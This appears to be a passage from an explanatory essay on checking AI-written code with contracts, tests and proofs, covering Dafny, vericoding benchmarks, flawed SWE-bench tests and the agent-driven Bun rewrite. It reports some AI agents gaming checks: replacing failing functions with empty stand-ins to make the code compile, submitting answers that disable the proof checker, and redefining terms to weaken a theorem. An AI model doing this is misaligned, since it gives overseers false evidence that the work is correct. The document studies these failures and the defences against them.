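| The repaired STORM gate approves a topic only after "Yes." | Reading the code |
| Every path through a verified Soteria plan obeys the formulas | A machine-checked proof, if the tools keep to their contracts |
| Ten steps at 99% all succeed at least 90% of the time | A mathematical proof |
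| Each of those steps succeeds 99% of the time | Tests on a sample of tasks |
| The formulas express the airline's policy | People who checked a model's draft |
| An agent's explanation is faithful to its evidence | A model acting as judge |
| A topic is suitable for STORM | A model acting as judge |

A proof can depend on claims lower in the table. Soteria's proofs are useful to the airline only if the formulas express its policy, and the 90% figure for a chain holds only if the tests measured the rate for each step correctly.

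A team can test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. If violations are rare, most of the judge's alarms may be false, as with the monitor for a car's operating domain. That many false alarms may be acceptable when sorting complaints by urgency. For payments, a limit in code is safer, and the judge can check what the limit doesn't cover. The call to the judge is also an LLM call, so the program has to handle verdicts that are empty, unreadable or late.

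## Does it help if a model writes ordinary code instead?

A finished product that calls a model needs checks around every reply. For some tasks, developers can avoid this by using the model during development to write ordinary code. For example, a shop can ask the model once for a function that calculates refunds from the order and the policy, instead of asking it how much to refund for each broken kettle. The product then runs that function without calling the model.

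The function gives the same answer for the same order every time, and it stays the same when the shop switches to another model. It has branches and types and can have a contract, so all the methods for checking hand-written code apply. A proof about the code is just as valid if a model wrote it. People still have to state what the function should do. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days and nobody states whether the day of delivery counts, the generated code will implement one reading or the other.

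### One function, three checks

Developers can check generated code by reading it, testing it or proving it correct. Dafny, the verifier that checked Soteria's plans, is also a programming language. In this Dafny example, a person could write the first four lines and leave the rest to a model:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
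{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition is that the list a is not empty (|a| is its length). The postconditions are that the result m occurs in the list and that no element is larger than m. The last invariant is that m is at least as large as each of the first k elements. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so this invariant becomes the second postcondition.

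Dafny tries to prove each step with an automatic solver and reports an error if the proof fails. It rejects false invariants, so a reviewer who trusts Dafny has to read only the contract.

Suppose the model had made the common mistake of starting with m = 0 before comparing every element with m. The function would still return 7 for [3, 7, 5] and 9 for [4, 9], so a tester who tried only those lists would approve it. But it would return 0 for [−5, −2]. An attentive reader might notice the mistake. Dafny would reject the program, because 0 might not be in the list.

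With a weaker contract, the faulty program would pass:

| Program | Tests on [3, 7, 5] and [4, 9] | Full contract | Without "m in a" | Without "no element is larger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | passes | meets it | meets it | meets it |
| Starts from 0 | passes | breaks it | meets it | breaks it |
| Returns the first element | fails | breaks it | breaks it | meets it |

Reading the code is slow, but it can reveal problems that neither the tests nor the contract covers, such as a program that takes far too long to run.

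### The vericoding benchmark

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models can write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description. They collected 12,504 formal specifications from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They used language models to translate many of these between Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and Lean (a language for programs and machine-checked proofs).

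One task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of digits with the ones digit first. The contract requires every digit of the result to be 0 or 1, and the value of the result to equal the sum of the inputs. The list [1, 1] stands for 1 + 2·1 = 3, so adding it to itself should give 6, which is [0, 1, 1]. If the contract didn't restrict the digits, a program could satisfy it without carrying. It could add the lists position by position and return [2, 2], whose value is also 2 + 2·2 = 6.

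For most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts. After a failed attempt, the model received the verifier's error messages. A separate check rejected answers that switched off the proof checker.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The tasks differed somewhat between languages, so the table doesn't compare the languages alone. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Verus programs have to deal with the largest value a machine integer can hold. They think models did worst in Lean because the Lean they were trained on was mostly mathematics.

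A program counted as a success whenever the verifier accepted it. When the researchers inspected a random sample of successes, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the program had a valid proof for a specification that didn't match the task its designers intended.

### Newer results

Models have since become much better at finding proofs. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave coding agents 100 proof tasks about existing programs from Lean software projects. Without special proof tools, Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 of them, depending on the model and its settings. One agent solved 93 for $69 in total. These tasks were far smaller than the seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years, but writing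 proofs may become less of an obstacle than it used to be.

Some of the 100 tasks came from projects whose own lemmas contained unproved steps, so a proof could compile and still depend on something nobody had proved. When Lwin counted only proofs that relied on Lean's three standard axioms, the same agents solved 82 to 89 of the tasks.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that the prover EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks in an established benchmark "by proof or refutation". A refutation shows that a claim about a program is false, so the result doesn't mean that 189 programs are correct. EasyProver also proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements about solutions to competitive programming problems.

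Benchmarks can also make the work look easier than it is by leaving helpful lemmas in place. *SeVerus* (2026) took existing Verus projects and removed this supporting material step by step. For all three models it tested, success fell and cost rose as more was removed.

Writing a whole project is harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. The unmet specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants, which the agent would have had to discover and prove once for the whole project. Newer models may do better.

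In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one of its own. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithm. The specifications permitted these replacements, just as the definition of sorting permits both insertion sort and merge sort. Developers who need the faster program have to include speed in the specification.

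### Mistakes in the specification

As proofs take less work, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from errors in the specifications. Tools can find some of these errors. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, or that several specifications contradict each other, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. But they acknowledge that the method can't show that a specification is correct or complete.

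An agent can also weaken a specification without editing it. In Lwin's example, a theorem uses the term IsGreatest, which means that a number belongs to a set and nothing in the set is larger. If the agent redefines IsGreatest to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem looks the same but no longer rules out returning the first element. Lwin's system therefore rejects new definitions that change the meaning of names in the theorem.

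A specification that was wrong from the start is harder to detect. *SkillForge* (2026) generates Dafny programs from plain English and reports a 5.1% gap caused by verified programs whose meaning differed from that of the reference solution. Ordinary tests can expose a program that meets a wrong specification. *AxDafny* (2026) describes converting verified programs to Python and running them on the original problems' tests.

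Tests can be bad specifications too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change is right. In 2024, software engineers had screened the problems to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

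| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the report doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails |
| The tests require extra behaviour | 18.8% | The report describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check the repair of three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

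OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower among the other 362. Even if all of those were sound, the 82 flawed problems would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These tests reject correct programs, which is unfair to a model but would not by itself put a bad program into use. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, some because of the opposite problem, tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while a review by AI agents, checked by a researcher, put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

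Developers could also ask a model to write the specification. Sahu, Bothra and colleagues tried this in *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) for systems that run large internet services. Their "specification" is a list of what a system achieves and what it needs to run, which is broader than a contract for a function. Gemini 3 Pro wrote lists for 11 software systems and five kinds of hardware, and the researchers compared them with a human expert's.

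For hardware, the model matched the expert almost perfectly. For software, 20 of the 45 properties it listed were wrong, and it left out 22 that the expert had included. (Sahu and colleagues report a failure rate of 43%, but these counts give 44%.) One mistake concerned a tool that adds and removes copies of a program as demand changes. The tool needs other software to manage the copies, and the model listed Kubernetes as the only option, although the prompt mentioned a compatible alternative. An automatic planner that relied on this list would reject a working design that used the alternative.

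The model also found 14 correct properties that the expert had omitted. The study covers one model and a small number of systems, so the error rate may be quite different for others. Still, the results suggest having a model draft a specification for an expert to correct, as Sahu and colleagues recommend.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code until May 2026, when AI agents translated it into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised the translation. He created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so his account is not independent, though it does list what went wrong.

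Nobody wrote a formal specification for Bun, but its existing test suite and old Zig code together served as one. The test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On one Linux system, it ran 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. The Zig code specified the rest of the behaviour, because the agents had to translate it file by file and keep its behaviour the same.

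Using old code as a specification preserves its unintended behaviour, as programmers had found with Windows. For example, one Zig routine read text two bytes at a time and ignored any single byte left over at the end. The Rust routine that replaced it stopped the program when a byte was left over, and the developers restored the old behaviour. The agents also copied a mistake in the old code, which used a position one past the end of a table.

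Rust's types added guarantees about memory. A program has to release each piece of memory once, after its last use. In Zig, programmers have to arrange this themselves, and their mistakes had made Bun crash or leak memory. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects programs that use memory after releasing it or release it twice, and it inserts most of the clean-up code automatically. Rust doesn't prevent every leak, but automatic clean-up helped the team fix one they had been unable to fix in Zig. After 2,000 builds of a test project in one process, the old Bun used 6,745 megabytes and the new one used 609.

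The compiler also gave the agents precise feedback. At one stage, it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in parallel. But when told to get everything to compile, the agents began replacing failing functions with empty stand-ins. The resulting code met that goal but could not have replaced Bun. Sumner changed the instructions and had reviewing agents reject such workarounds.

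The compiler left a good deal unchecked. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes responsibility for some of the memory rules. Many of these blocks connect Bun to libraries in C and C++, which Rust's compiler doesn't check. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection, then freed memory the library was still using. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent found the mistake.

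The types also don't describe what Bun should do. It passed its whole test suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged the new code, but users and developers later found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version. He reports that the team has fixed them all. These two had different causes:

| Regression | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live updates of some web pages stopped working | In Zig, a check also performed a necessary step. Rust omits this kind of check, and the step with it, from released versions |
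| Large projects exceeded a limit on stored file names | An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 |

The first fault did not occur in the version developers use for debugging. The types were correct in both cases, so the compiler did not flag either fault.

One person couldn't practically read a million new lines. Sumner read many of them alongside the old code, and two agents reviewed each change without seeing its author's reasoning. All the agents ran on the same kind of model, so they may have missed some of the same errors, like the pairs of agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. The team has since added automated searches for crashes and more security reviews. Nobody has proved Bun correct, and the specification needed for a proof doesn't exist.

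### Tasks that nobody can write as a program

Compilers, tests and proof checkers may also explain why models have improved so quickly at programming. In November 2025, Karpathy argued that the best predictor of whether AI can learn a task is whether the task is verifiable. A model can practise such a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and have them scored automatically. Generating code meets all three conditions. The argument also implies that a flawed test would be worse in training than in a benchmark, because training would reward the model for writing programs that pass it.

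Verifiability in Karpathy's sense is a weaker requirement than a contract. A computer can automatically score any pedestrian detector against a set of labelled photographs, so a detector can be trained without a postcondition.

Asking a model to write the detector as ordinary code doesn't supply the missing definition. The model might produce a readable but unreliable rule, like the earlier one about warm, upright shapes. It might instead write a program that trains a neural network, and the weights would again determine the behaviour that matters.

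In many tasks, people can define only part of the required behaviour. In the car, a model could write the braking rule, and Dafny could prove that the rule brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. In the shop, a model may still have to read each complaint to work out what the customer wants, but a function with a contract can calculate the refund.
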